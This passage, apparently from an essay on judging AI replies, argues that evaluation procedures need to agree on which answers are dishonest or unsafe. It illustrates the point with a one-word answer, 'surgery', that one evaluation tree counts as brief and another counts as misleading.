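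The fourth position therefore requires good procedures to agree about which replies are dishonest or unsafe, even if they disagree about which is best. Agreement of this kind seems more likely, since people with very different priorities can recognise the same lie, but it isn't certain. The one-word answer "surgery" might count as brief under the factor tree, because the driver asked for one word, but as misleading under the outcome tree, because it leaves out the one risk that could lose her the job.
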